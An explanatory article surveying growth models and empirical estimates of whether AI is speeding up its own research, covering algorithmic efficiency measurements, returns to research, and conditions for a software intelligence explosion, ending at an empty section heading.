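# Is AI speeding up its own development? The empirical studies and growth models

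## What does it mean for AI to accelerate its own development?

AI companies use their own AI systems to write code, run experiments and look for better ways of training the next model. Many researchers argue that this help makes AI progress faster. Some also argue that the speed-up will compound, because each improved model is better at AI research. Economists, forecasters and the companies themselves have tried to estimate how fast algorithms improve, how much more an engineer gets done with an AI assistant, and how much harder each discovery is than the last. Their answers differ, partly because these things are hard to measure and partly because people use the same words for different claims.

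### The inputs and the loop

An AI model gets better when its developer trains it with more computing power, better data or better algorithms. Training compute is the computation used to train the final model that people use. "Algorithms" here means the model's design and training procedures. Researchers express algorithmic progress as algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If efficiency triples, the same capability needs a third of the compute. Data and algorithms are hard to separate completely. For example, a better filter for training text counts as a gain in algorithmic efficiency because it lowers the compute needed for a given capability, even though the developer changed only the data.

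Better algorithms come from research, which takes people, AI systems that work as researchers, and experimental compute. Experimental compute is the computation used for trial runs that inform the final model but don't produce it. Economists combine these three inputs into one quantity, research effort. If an AI model finds a faster way to do the arithmetic of training, its developer can train a better model on the same chips in the same time, and the better model may find the next improvement sooner. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls this the core feedback loop.

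Another feedback loop runs through revenue. Better AI brings in money that pays for more chips and data, which in turn make AI better. Cunningham and colleagues think this is clearly happening inside AI companies, but they expect the larger economic loops to be slower. They leave those larger loops out of their main calculation, which estimates what better algorithms could do with a fixed supply of chips.

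### Three claims under one name

All of this is usually called recursive self-improvement, but the term has no settled meaning. Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, who also co-wrote the paper, compared uses of the term in a note for METR, a research organisation that assesses risks from advanced AI. Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, among others, apply it to any feedback from AI to AI development. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, use it only for AI that improves itself fully autonomously. The paper avoids the term for technical purposes and treats the claims behind it separately.

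The weakest claim is that AI raises the pace of progress. For example, an AI assistant might cut the time a laboratory takes to double its algorithmic efficiency from twelve months to nine. The claim would be true even if the doubling time then stayed at nine months.

Self-sustaining acceleration is a stronger condition, in which progress keeps getting faster even though human labour, compute and all other outside inputs stay constant. In the same laboratory, the doubling time would keep falling, to eight months and then seven, with no new staff or chips. When better software alone produces this on a fixed stock of chips, it is commonly called a software intelligence explosion.

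The most extreme claim is that AI capability goes to infinity in finite time. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this case. No physical system reaches infinity, so the claim is best read as describing an equation. In practice, progress would be very fast until it reached a limit that the equation leaves out.

Evidence for one of these claims may not be evidence for another. If engineers report that they do twice as much work with AI, that is evidence about whether AI raises the pace of development, but not about whether the pace will keep rising by itself.

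### The Jones equation

Economists had a tool for this problem before anyone applied it to AI. Growth models of the early 1990s implied that more researchers should mean faster growth. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrialised countries contradicts this, and proposed a modified model that fits the record. Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, gives its research equation in a simple form:

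dA/dt = ν × L × A^φ

A is the stock of knowledge, or algorithmic efficiency when the model is applied to AI. The left-hand side is the growth in A per unit of time, L is the number of researchers, and ν is a constant that sets the scale. The rate of discovery therefore depends on the number of researchers and on how much they have already discovered.

Because this is a power function, the exponent φ is also an elasticity, the percentage change in output when one input rises by one percent and the others stay fixed. If φ is 0.5, a one percent larger stock of knowledge raises the flow of discoveries by about half a percent. A positive φ means that past discoveries help researchers make new ones, which Jones calls standing on shoulders. With a negative φ, past discoveries make new ones harder to find, just as each fish caught in a pond makes the next harder to catch. The elasticity with respect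 to L is 1 in this version, so twice as many researchers make twice as many discoveries. Many later versions give L an exponent below 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, ν × L / A^(1−φ). When efficiency doubles and the number of researchers stays constant, the growth rate is multiplied by 2^(φ−1). The table shows the results for three exponents, assuming the first doubling of efficiency takes twelve months.

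| Exponent φ | Growth rate after each doubling, relative to before | Length of the first four doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 12, 17, 24 and 34 months |
| 1 | 1 | 12, 12, 12 and 12 months |
| 1.2 | 1.15 | 12, 10.4, 9.1 and 7.9 months |

With an exponent of 0.5, efficiency keeps rising, but each doubling takes about 41 percent longer than the one before. To keep the pace steady, the laboratory would need about 41 percent more researchers each time efficiency doubled. Research may therefore be getting harder even if progress has long been steady, because the number of researchers may have grown fast enough to compensate.

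An exponent of exactly 1 gives steady exponential growth, and any lasting departure from 1 ends it. At 1.2, the acceleration sustains itself. Each doubling takes 13 percent less time than the last, so infinitely many doublings fit into the first 7.7 years. At any fixed exponent above 1, then, a self-sustaining acceleration is also an explosion in the mathematical sense.

The two diverge when the exponent changes, which Cunningham and colleagues think is likely. In one of their examples, a training process has two necessary parts whose compute requirements add up. Suppose each part uses half of the compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI reduces that part's compute to zero, overall efficiency only doubles, and further progress requires improving the other part. Some improvements also have a low ceiling. For example, code that already uses 50 percent of the chips'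 capacity can improve by at most a factor of two. A laboratory in this position might see a self-reinforcing acceleration that lasts for a while and then stalls, which the paper calls a growth spurt.

### Why automating research does not settle the question

The idea of an intelligence explosion predates the Jones equation. Good (1965) reasoned in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine that far surpassed humans at all such work could design still better machines, and an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) asked how much more intelligence an AI system gains when it uses its intelligence to improve itself. It compared this process to the chain reaction in the first nuclear reactor, where each neutron led on average to k new ones. With k below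 1 the reaction dies away, and at the reactor's value of 1.0006 it doubled every two minutes. A reaction with a fixed k above 1 grows at a constant percentage rate, which matches an exponent of exactly 1 in the Jones equation. A self-sustaining acceleration needs a larger exponent. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) brought the question into growth theory by letting AI take over tasks in the research equation.

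Their analysis does not support Good's use of "unquestionably". Suppose AI systems do all the research, and the amount they do is proportional to algorithmic efficiency. L is then proportional to A, so the right-hand side becomes a constant times A^(1+φ). The growth rate rises only if φ is above zero. If φ is −0.5, the total exponent is 0.5, and the growth rate falls to 0.71 of its former value each time A doubles, as in the first row of the table.

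Aghion and colleagues suggest one reason to expect a better φ for AI than for people. Human researchers must spend more and more years learning what others have found, and an AI system that can absorb far more of that knowledge might avoid this burden. But if ideas are getting harder to find because the good ones are running out, AI systems doing research would face the same shortage.

Full automation might not speed up AI research at first. Cunningham and colleagues count research as automatable once AI can make improvements at least as good as human researchers' for the same cost. A company that replaced its researchers with AI systems that only just met this standard would get the same research for the same money. It would gain later if the systems became cheaper or better.

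The effect of partial automation depends on how easily one kind of work replaces another. If some essential tasks remain human and nothing can replace them, those tasks limit how much automation can help. Aghion and colleagues show that a one-off increase in automation then raises the level of research output but leaves the long-run growth rate unchanged (for φ below 1). If the tasks replace one another more easily, growth can explode before AI does all of them. Charles Jones has since pointed out an error in the published proof of this last result, and credits the economist Phil Trammell with a correct proof.

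AI currently does some of the research and people do the rest. For this mixed case, Cunningham and colleagues add the elasticities of two routes from existing efficiency to new discoveries. The direct route has elasticity φ. In the other route, efficiency raises AI capability, and capability raises the flow of discoveries, so the route's elasticity is the product of the elasticities of these two steps. In an invented example, φ is 0.5, one percent more efficiency raises capability by 2 percent, and one percent more capability raises the flow of discoveries by 0.2 percent. The AI route then contributes 0.4, for a total of 0.9. Each doubling of efficiency reduces the growth rate to 0.93 of its former value, compared with 0.71 without the AI route, but the loop still does not sustain itself because the total is below 1. If the last elasticity were 0.3, the total would be 1.1 and the loop would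 sustain itself. Using very rough figures, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that today's loop is below the threshold and getting stronger.

### Measuring capability

That sum includes capability, which has no natural unit. Two measures dominate the debate, and Cunningham and colleagues mention both but warn that they have flaws.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, into a single score per model. It estimates both how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is, so models that took different tests can be compared on one scale. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above its predecessor, Opus 4.7, and 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. The index doesn't cover skills that the benchmarks don't test, including much of what researchers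 do, such as choosing a question worth asking or noticing that a result is too good to be true. A point on the index also doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of useful work. To calculate an elasticity, Cunningham and colleagues therefore had to choose a conversion, and they treat capability as the exponential of the score. A different conversion would change the individual elasticities, but not the strength of the loop as a whole.

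METR's time horizon has a more intuitive unit, the time a task takes a skilled human. METR estimates this time for each task in a set, tests AI models on the same tasks, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50 percent. At that rate, a horizon of four hours means that the model completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours. The four hours measure the person's time, not the model's, and a model that fails half the time cannot be left to do such tasks unsupervised. The tasks come mostly from software and have results that a program can check. Few depend on colleagues, on knowledge of a particular organisation, or on slow and ambiguous feedback.

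These gaps matter more if AI improves unevenly. Cunningham and colleagues consider a "narrow" acceleration plausible, in which AI rapidly improves at tasks with easily checked answers, including the optimisation of algorithms, while broader abilities lag behind. Both measures are weighted towards easily checked tasks, so they could show an acceleration that has little effect on the rest of the economy. Neither measure identifies causes, since a model trained with ten times the compute can get the same score as one trained with better algorithms.

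### The quantities that decide the matter

Inferring feedback from a rising score requires four more quantities. The first is the speed of algorithmic progress, which is needed to work out how much of the improvement comes from research and how much from bigger training runs. The second is the returns to research, usually written r, which is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the fully automated example above, growth speeds up only if r is greater than 1. The third is how much compute research needs, because even a million AI researchers may achieve little if they have to wait for chips to run their experiments. The fourth is how much faster algorithms improve when the AI systems working on them become more capable. In their note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill call this the most uncertain relationship in the model.

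## How fast do AI algorithms improve, and how is that measured?

Researchers can count the arithmetic operations used to train a model, known as training compute, and test the finished model, but they cannot directly observe how efficient its algorithms are. Instead, they estimate how much of the gain in capability comes from growth in training compute and treat the rest as algorithmic progress. Economists measure productivity growth in much the same way, as a residual. Published estimates of the improvement in AI's algorithmic efficiency range from about 2-fold to 60-fold a year, partly because the studies measure different things and partly because the data are limited.

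### The residual method

The simplest way to measure gains in algorithmic efficiency is to compare two models that get the same score. If the newer model came out two years later and used a ninth of the training compute, efficiency rose ninefold in two years, or threefold a year.

Such matched pairs are rare, because developers usually spend more compute on each new model and get a higher score. The calculation then needs another number, which is how much the score rises when compute grows and the algorithms stay the same. Suppose the best score rose in one year by as much as a fifteenfold increase in compute would have raised it under the old algorithms. If compute actually grew fivefold, better algorithms supplied the remaining factor of three. (Fivefold is about the real rate for the most compute-intensive models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).) As a formula:

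ln(efficiency gain) = (rise in score) / k − ln(growth in training compute)

The slope k is the number of points the score rises when the natural logarithm of compute rises by one and the algorithms don't change.

The residual includes the effect of everything other than compute, such as better training data, along with any error in the compute figures. If a developer used twice as much compute for its newest model as an outsider assumed, the outsider's estimate of the efficiency gain is double the true one. The slope, k, affects the estimate even more. When k is low, extra compute raises the score only slightly, so the same rise in score implies a larger contribution from algorithms.

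### The starting point: text prediction from 2012 to 2023

Most later work starts from an estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for more than 400 language models, mostly from published papers, and found the information they needed for 231. They measured performance by loss, the size of a model's errors when it predicts the next piece of a text, on Wikipedia articles and an older collection called Penn Treebank.

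They began with a scaling law, a formula that relates loss to the size of a training run:

L = E + a/N^α + b/D^β

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and D is the amount of training text. E is the error that no model can remove, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues then replaced N and D with "effective" amounts that grow exponentially with the publication date, so that a 2020 model performs as if it were larger and trained on more text than a 2015 model with the same N and D. Fitting the formula to the data gives a growth rate for each effective amount. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the sum of the two rates is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency.

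Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula and compared how well each predicted the loss of models left out of the fit. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, so efficiency grew 2.7-fold a year, which other researchers usually round to three. The 95 percent confidence interval for the halving time is 4.5 to 14.3 months, or a yearly gain of between 6.3-fold and 1.8-fold. When they combined the ten best versions, the median barely changed, but the interval widened to between 1.5 and 17.6 months. A halving time of 1.5 months would mean a 256-fold gain every year.

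Extending the central estimate from 2014 to 2023 implies a total gain of about 22,000-fold, while physical compute grew about a millionfold. Ho and colleagues are cautious about the 22,000-fold figure because they don't see a gain of even 10,000-fold anywhere in their data. They also point out that developers introduced better algorithms and larger training runs at the same time, which makes it hard to separate their effects.

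### Later estimates

The 2024 figure covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. It leaves out post-training, which later turns the text predictor into a useful assistant, and techniques such as reasoning step by step before answering.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, included these by using METR's time horizon as the measure of capability. They estimated how the horizon grows with compute from two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each trained at several sizes with nearly the same methods. One percent more training compute lengthened the horizon by about 0.45 percent. Between 2019 and 2025 the horizon doubled roughly every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. At that elasticity, compute alone would have had to grow about fourteenfold a year to produce the same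 growth. If compute grew fourfold a year, better algorithms accounted for the remaining factor of about 3.5, which matches their estimate. The confidence interval runs from 1.9-fold to 37-fold. Whitfill and colleagues warn that two families are a weak basis for generalising, and they measured the Llama models' horizons less carefully than METR normally does.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied the method to the combined benchmark score that underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index, using data on 179 models. Their central estimate is sixfold a year, with a range from 1 to 50. They took the slope from three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, and the slope differs between generations. The best available score rose by about 0.55 units a year. With unchanged algorithms, a developer would need about 16 times the compute to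 get that rise at the LLaMA 2 slope of 0.20, and almost 100 times at the LLaMA 3.1 slope of 0.12. Using the LLaMA 3.1 slope instead of the LLaMA 2 slope therefore raises the estimate of algorithmic progress from fourfold to twentyfold a year. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 slope but found no strong reason to drop it.

They also estimated the slope from all the models at once, which gave 2.7-fold a year. This probably understates progress, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so the slope attributes some of the effect of better algorithms to compute. A plain regression on compute and release date gave 20-fold. Direct comparisons of models with similar scores gave anything from 2-fold to 400-fold, depending on the level of capability. Such comparisons can be badly misleading. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and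 performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute, which would be a 244-million-fold gain in a year if treated as a monthly trend.

Cunningham and colleagues list a February 2026 estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI of tenfold a year for the whole process. In December 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research group, estimated catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to match something that the best models could already do, at 16 to 60 times a year. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on whether governments will stay able to restrain advanced AI, gives a range of 3 to 60 times a year without separating catch-up progress from progress at the frontier.

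| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.7 (1.8 to 6.3) | Pretraining, by loss |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5 (1.9 to 37) | Whole process, by time horizon |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 (1 to 50) | Whole process, by combined benchmark score |
| Ho, February 2026 | 10 | Whole process |
| MIRI, December 2025 | 16 to 60 | Catch-up to existing capabilities |

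### Why the estimates differ

Some of the difference is real. A measure based on pretraining loss misses the gain from reasoning models, which spend more computation on thinking before they answer. Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated in 2025 that this change was worth as much as ten times more pretraining compute, a figure cited in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). A gain of that size within a year or two raises any average that includes it. The data for the 2.7-fold estimate end in 2023, before this gain.

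The distinction between frontier progress and catch-up matters just as much. A developer trying to match last year's best model knows the goal is reachable and can copy published methods. It can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, which is called distillation. The small model then looks very efficient, but only because nobody counts the compute used to train the large one. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main 2025 estimate for this reason, though developers often don't disclose which of their models are distilled. Including the known ones lowered the central estimate only from sixfold to fivefold.

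*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) also finds that technical progress has its largest effects below the frontier. At the frontier, it attributes most of the advance to training compute, and only modest parts to algorithms that all developers share or to company-specific methods. Estimating when a small cluster could train a dangerous model requires the catch-up rate. The frontier rate is more relevant to the feedback loop, which depends on AI systems that do research better than any before them.

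Benchmark scores and loss may also diverge because developers can direct training towards the skills that popular benchmarks test. Any resulting gain in scores would count as algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues looked for this effect in the 2025 data by comparing benchmarks that AI companies report with benchmarks they don't. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, but the difference was not statistically significant.

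All the recent figures depend on estimates of training compute, which Cunningham and colleagues note are uncertain for models since 2024. They ask companies to publish the real numbers. Until the companies do, the residual is least reliable for the years in which AI might have begun to speed up research. The choice of rate also affects later calculations of the returns to research, which are the growth of efficiency divided by the growth of research effort.

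### Gains that depend on scale

A residual cannot show which inventions produced the progress. To find out, Gundlach and colleagues trained small models in experiments called ablations. They started from a modern Transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, and replaced one component at a time with its older version. For each change, they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

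Most of the changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested produced gains of less than a factor of two. Together, the changes, including the move from the LSTM to the Transformer, produced a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Published estimates for changes they didn't test, such as better data, bring the total to about 76. The residual method had given 22,000, about 290 times as much.

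Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, which closed much of the gap. Ten times as much compute reduced an LSTM's avoidable loss by about 14 percent and a Transformer's by about 19 percent, so the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The researchers extended the two curves to the compute budgets of 2023 and estimated a 352-fold gain from the move to early Transformers.

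A second change, in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training text, also matters more at scale. A rule that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020 favoured larger models, but in 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues showed that model size and data should grow in the same proportion. The earlier rule wastes more compute as budgets grow. By 2023, switching rules would have reduced the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 3.7, if developers really did follow the first rule and then the second.

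Together with smaller improvements, this gives a total gain of 3,360-fold from 2012 to 2023, or about 2.1-fold a year. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, which is the natural scale for gains that multiply. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools four estimates of efficiency progress and notes that the one based on retraining old designs is much lower than the others.

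The total of 3,360 is very uncertain. It is extrapolated from scaling experiments whose largest Transformer had 29 million parameters to a training run of about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the trend value for notable models in 2023. If the difference between the two slopes were 25 percent smaller or larger, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even under the less sensitive of two calculation methods. Few researchers have worked on scaling up LSTMs, so better settings might also narrow the difference between the slopes. The finding that most of the gain depends on scale is more robust, since it holds under all these variations. The remaining gap between 3,360 and 22,000 may exist because the 22,000 is too high. Gundlach and colleagues report an argument by Parker Whitfill that models with more compute also tend to look more efficient in the historical data, and that correcting for this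 could reduce the 22,000 by about a factor of ten.

Scale dependence also makes the measured rate of progress depend on the baseline. In a hypothetical series of Transformers, every model uses the same algorithms, including a "mixture of experts" design that activates only part of the network at a time, and only the compute grows from one model to the next. Compared with LSTMs, their efficiency appears to rise by 63 percent a year, even though the algorithms have not changed, because larger Transformers have a larger advantage. But each model has the same twofold advantage over an ordinary Transformer, so that comparison shows no progress.

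If this is right, the developers with the most compute have gained the most from new algorithms. For tiny training runs of around 10^16 operations, Gundlach and colleagues think that progress over the whole period may amount to only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would give for hardware over ten years. Some inventions may also look useless in small trials and prove valuable only in large ones. A halt in the growth of compute would then stop existing ideas from gaining value and make new ones harder to recognise.

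### Better algorithms on the same chips

A software intelligence explosion would have to happen on a fixed stock of chips, so much depends on what better algorithms can do without more compute. The usual assumption is that capability depends on the product of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, C = A × T. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme alternative:

C = min(A, T) × T

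Because the extreme formula uses the smaller of A and T, better algorithms help only up to a limit set by the scale of training. Suppose A and T both start at 10, so that C is 100. If both rise to 100, C rises to 10,000. Compute has grown tenfold and C a hundredfold, so the residual method gives a tenfold algorithmic gain, just as it would under the usual formula. If T then stays at 100 while AI researchers raise A to a million, C rises to 100 million under the usual formula but stays at 10,000 under the extreme one, because the smaller of A and T is still 100.

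The two formulas fit this history equally well, but only the first allows a software intelligence explosion. Nobody claims that the second, extreme formula is literally true. Still, because it fits the same data, we can't assume that past rates of progress, measured while compute was growing several-fold a year, would continue if compute stopped growing.

A reasonable reply is that researchers looked for algorithms that work well at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. With a fixed supply of chips, they would look for improvements that work at the scale they have, and the historical record is little guide to how many of those exist. Cunningham and colleagues give a figure that supports this reply. By 2026, the training time needed to match the pretraining loss of GPT-2, a model from 2019, had fallen about 700-fold. That is roughly 2.5-fold a year for a fixed target,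 so growing training runs can't explain it. It does not show that the same is possible at the frontier, where developers have no larger model to learn from. The fall is also far more than the ablations would predict, and one possible explanation for the difference is the training data, which Gundlach and colleagues did not vary in their experiments.

### How much of the progress is better data?

Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that most algorithmic progress comes from better training data. On this view, models improved mainly because developers learned to filter web text, bought or wrote better examples, and used existing models to generate new ones, and less because of changes in network design or training procedure. Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han made a similar claim about pretraining in September 2026.

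The residual method cannot separate better data from better algorithms. As Ho and colleagues say in their 2024 paper, a model might need less text because the text got better or because the algorithm learned more from it. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large study that compared datasets directly. Most of the older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in training efficiency, although the study's creators claimed a tenfold gain for their own new dataset. A factor of three would explain little of a gain in the thousands. But such comparisons cover only pretraining text up to 2024, not the specially made problems and worked solutions that developers now use in post-training, where data could matter much more.

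Cunningham and colleagues mention data as a possible bottleneck, but they also cite a finding from the same 2024 paper that most algorithmic progress has come from using data more efficiently. In the comparison between a 2012 network and GPT-3, for example, better use of data accounts for about 17 percent of the improvement and better use of parameters for about 2 percent. A shortage of text matters less if algorithms keep getting more out of each text. The finding is weak evidence against Millidge, though, because the 17 percent includes any improvement in data quality.

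If Millidge is right, the measured rates stay the same, because better data already counts towards algorithmic efficiency, but the forecast of what automated researchers could achieve would change. A million AI systems with good ideas about network design would speed up only a small part of the process, and they would have to produce better data to speed up the rest. They may be able to do so in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers, although generating and checking examples also uses chips. In fields where good data comes from human experts or slow experiments, progress would depend on inputs that better software cannot supply, and past growth in efficiency would partly reflect growing spending on data. A laboratory's algorithmic progress could then slow if it automated its research but kept its data budget constant.

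## Do the returns to AI research diminish too quickly for a feedback loop?

If AI systems took over AI research, better algorithms would let the same chips run more AI researchers, but each new improvement would take more work as the easy ones ran out. Whether progress sped up or slowed down would depend on which effect was stronger. Researchers express this as the returns to research, r, which is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort (all the work ever put into the field) doubles. If r is 2, doubling cumulative effort doubles efficiency twice, so the same capability needs a quarter of the compute.

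A software intelligence explosion requires r above 1. Most central estimates for software are above 1, but their ranges are wide, and the estimates come from periods when researchers had more computing power every year.

### Why the threshold is 1

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) consider a case where AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and each doubling of efficiency lets the chips run twice as many equally good AI researchers. They work out what happens after the first doubling if it takes a month.

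If r is 0.7, one doubling of efficiency takes 1/0.7, or 1.43, doublings of cumulative effort. This multiplies cumulative effort by 2^1.43, or 2.69, so each doubling of efficiency needs 2.69 times as much new work as the one before. The workforce only doubles each time, so each doubling of efficiency takes 2.69/2, or 1.35, times as long as the last. The first five doublings take 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and progress keeps slowing.

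If r is 3, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^0.33, or 1.26, for each doubling, and each doubling takes 0.63 times as long as the last. The first five doublings take 30, 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. If r stayed at 3, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 81 days. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, so the doubling time is constant when r is 1.

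The same threshold follows from the Jones equation. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write it in terms of the growth rate of efficiency:

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

A is efficiency, I is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent β measures how quickly research gets harder and equals 1 − φ in the earlier notation. The exponent λ measures how much faster progress becomes when more researchers work at the same time. The returns to research are r = λ/β. If I grows in proportion to A, the right-hand side is proportional to A^(λ−β), so the growth rate rises only if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r is above 1.

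Progress can be fast even if r is below 1. With r at 0.7, the five doublings above still make the software 32 times better in 300 days, which Eth and Davidson very roughly compare to a year of progress at today's rate from better software and more compute combined. With r at 0.9 and a first doubling of three days, the software would double 30 times in the first year. If r is only just above 1, the acceleration is hard to notice at first. At 1.1, each doubling takes about 6 percent less time than the last.

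The threshold also changes if the AI workforce grows more slowly than measured efficiency. Most of the data cover the compute needed to train a model, but the number of AI researchers that fit on the chips depends on the compute needed to run one. Eth and Davidson point out that making a language model Z times smaller without reducing its capability cuts the compute for running it by a factor of Z and the compute for training it by Z². If all progress were like this, the workforce would grow with the square root of training efficiency, and r would have to exceed 2. They expect the two compute requirements to fall at similar rates, as OpenAI found for image recognition, where efficiency doubled every 15 months for running a model and every 16 for training one. A developer could also use more efficient training to make smarter AI researchers instead of more of them, which might lower the threshold.

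### A shortcut and where it fails

Nobody can add up all the work ever done in a field, so most estimates use growth rates instead. If efficiency and research effort both grow at steady exponential rates, the left-hand side of the equation is constant, and the right-hand side must be constant too. The fall in A^(−β) then exactly cancels the rise in I^λ:

β × g_A = λ × g_I, and therefore r = λ/β = g_A / g_I

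Here g_A and g_I are the growth rates of efficiency and effort. In image recognition, for example, efficiency doubled about every 9 months between 2012 and 2022, and the number of authors in the field doubled about every 13 months. Dividing 13 by 9 gives an r of roughly 1.45.

The shortcut can be very inaccurate when growth is not steady. If a laboratory never hires anyone, in a field where λ is 1 and β is 0.5, its efficiency still rises, though more and more slowly. Its effort doesn't grow, so the shortcut gives an infinite r when the true value is 2. A hiring boom makes the shortcut underestimate r, because effort jumps at once and the growth of efficiency catches up only gradually.

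Erdil and colleagues found a real example in Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They measured research effort by the number of tests completed each day on the project's testing platform. Efficiency grew 55 percent a year and the number of tests 23 percent, so the shortcut gives 2.4. When they fitted the full equation to the data, they got 0.83, which is on the other side of the threshold.

### Falling research productivity in the wider economy

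Economists estimated r for other kinds of research before anyone estimated it for AI. In 2020 Nicholas Bloom and colleagues concluded from US data on the whole economy and several industries that ideas are getting harder to find. Keeping up the same rate of progress took more and more researchers.

Erdil and colleagues reanalysed the figures for the whole economy. From 1948 to 2014, US total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, grew by 1.41 percent a year, while research effort grew by 5.15 percent a year. The shortcut gives an r of 0.27, and Bloom and colleagues' own method gives 0.32. If r were 0.32 in AI research, each doubling of efficiency would take more than four times as long as the one before, and the feedback loop would soon have little effect.

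Erdil and colleagues' own fit gave a similar value, about 0.25, but they could not rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that measured research effort had no effect on productivity. Effort and productivity rose almost in parallel, with a correlation of 0.974, so 67 years of data provide only about as much information as three independent observations for estimating λ and β separately. The shortcut relies on steady growth, which also makes the equation behind it almost impossible to test.

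The measure of research effort may be poor, so this doesn't mean that research is useless. Bloom and colleagues estimated effort by dividing national spending on intellectual property by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college, which stood in for researchers' wages. They also left out some cases they had hoped to include, such as the falling price of light, because they could not tell which research to count. Generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs all contributed to that fall.

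Computer hardware gives a very different result. Davidson had earlier estimated an r of about 7 for hardware over its history and about 5 for graphics chips from 2006 to 2022. Eth and Davidson think these figures may be too high, because some of the gains attributed to research came from larger factories and more experienced workers. Even so, r seems to vary so much between fields that the figure for the US economy is a weak guide to AI.

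### Estimates for software

Erdil and colleagues estimated r for five kinds of software. These include SAT solvers, which work out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, and software for linear programming, which finds the best solution to a problem with many constraints, such as a delivery schedule.

| Field | Time for efficiency to double | r by the shortcut | r by the fitted model |
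|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, 2013 to 2024 | not steady | 2.4 | 0.83 (standard error 0.15) |
| Image recognition, 2012 to 2022 | 9 months | 1.45 | 1.44 (0.82 to 2.42) |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015 to 2019 | 11 months | 1.66 | 1.58 (0.46 to 3.67) |
| SAT solvers, 1997 to 2018 | 2 years | 4.17 | 3.54 (1.28 to 6.90) |
| Linear programming, 1998 to 2018 | 6.3 years | 1.51 | 1.08 (0.25 to 3.10) |

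The ranges in brackets are 90 percent intervals. Only the one for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1.

Stockfish has by far the best data, with 255 measurements of the program's strength over time. The program improved abruptly in 2020, when its developers added a small neural network, so Erdil and colleagues used a model that allows for random variation and sudden jumps. Here they did find evidence that effort matters (p = 0.004), but they could not say with confidence that r is below 1. They also did not correct for the possibility that promising periods attract more effort.

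For each of the other four fields, they had only one measurement of progress, the average growth rate over the whole period, and they measured effort by the number of people who had published on the subject. They started with a wide range of possible values for r, from 0.03 to 37.5 with a median of 1, and used the growth rates to narrow it. In all four fields the result lies between the shortcut's answer and 1, so the method probably adds little to the shortcut except a realistic range of error.

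The growth rates are rough as well. The two-year doubling time for SAT solvers combines the usual two-year doubling time for hardware with a claim in another paper's abstract that better algorithms had helped at least as much as better hardware. The figure for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, measures how much practice the system needs, not how much compute. Erdil and colleagues call their conclusions tentative.

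Later work relies heavily on these few numbers. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, takes its software value of 1.25 from them. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* also draws on the 2024 estimates and notes that Eth and Davidson do the same. Agreement among these studies on the value of r is therefore not independent confirmation.

### Eth and Davidson's adjustments

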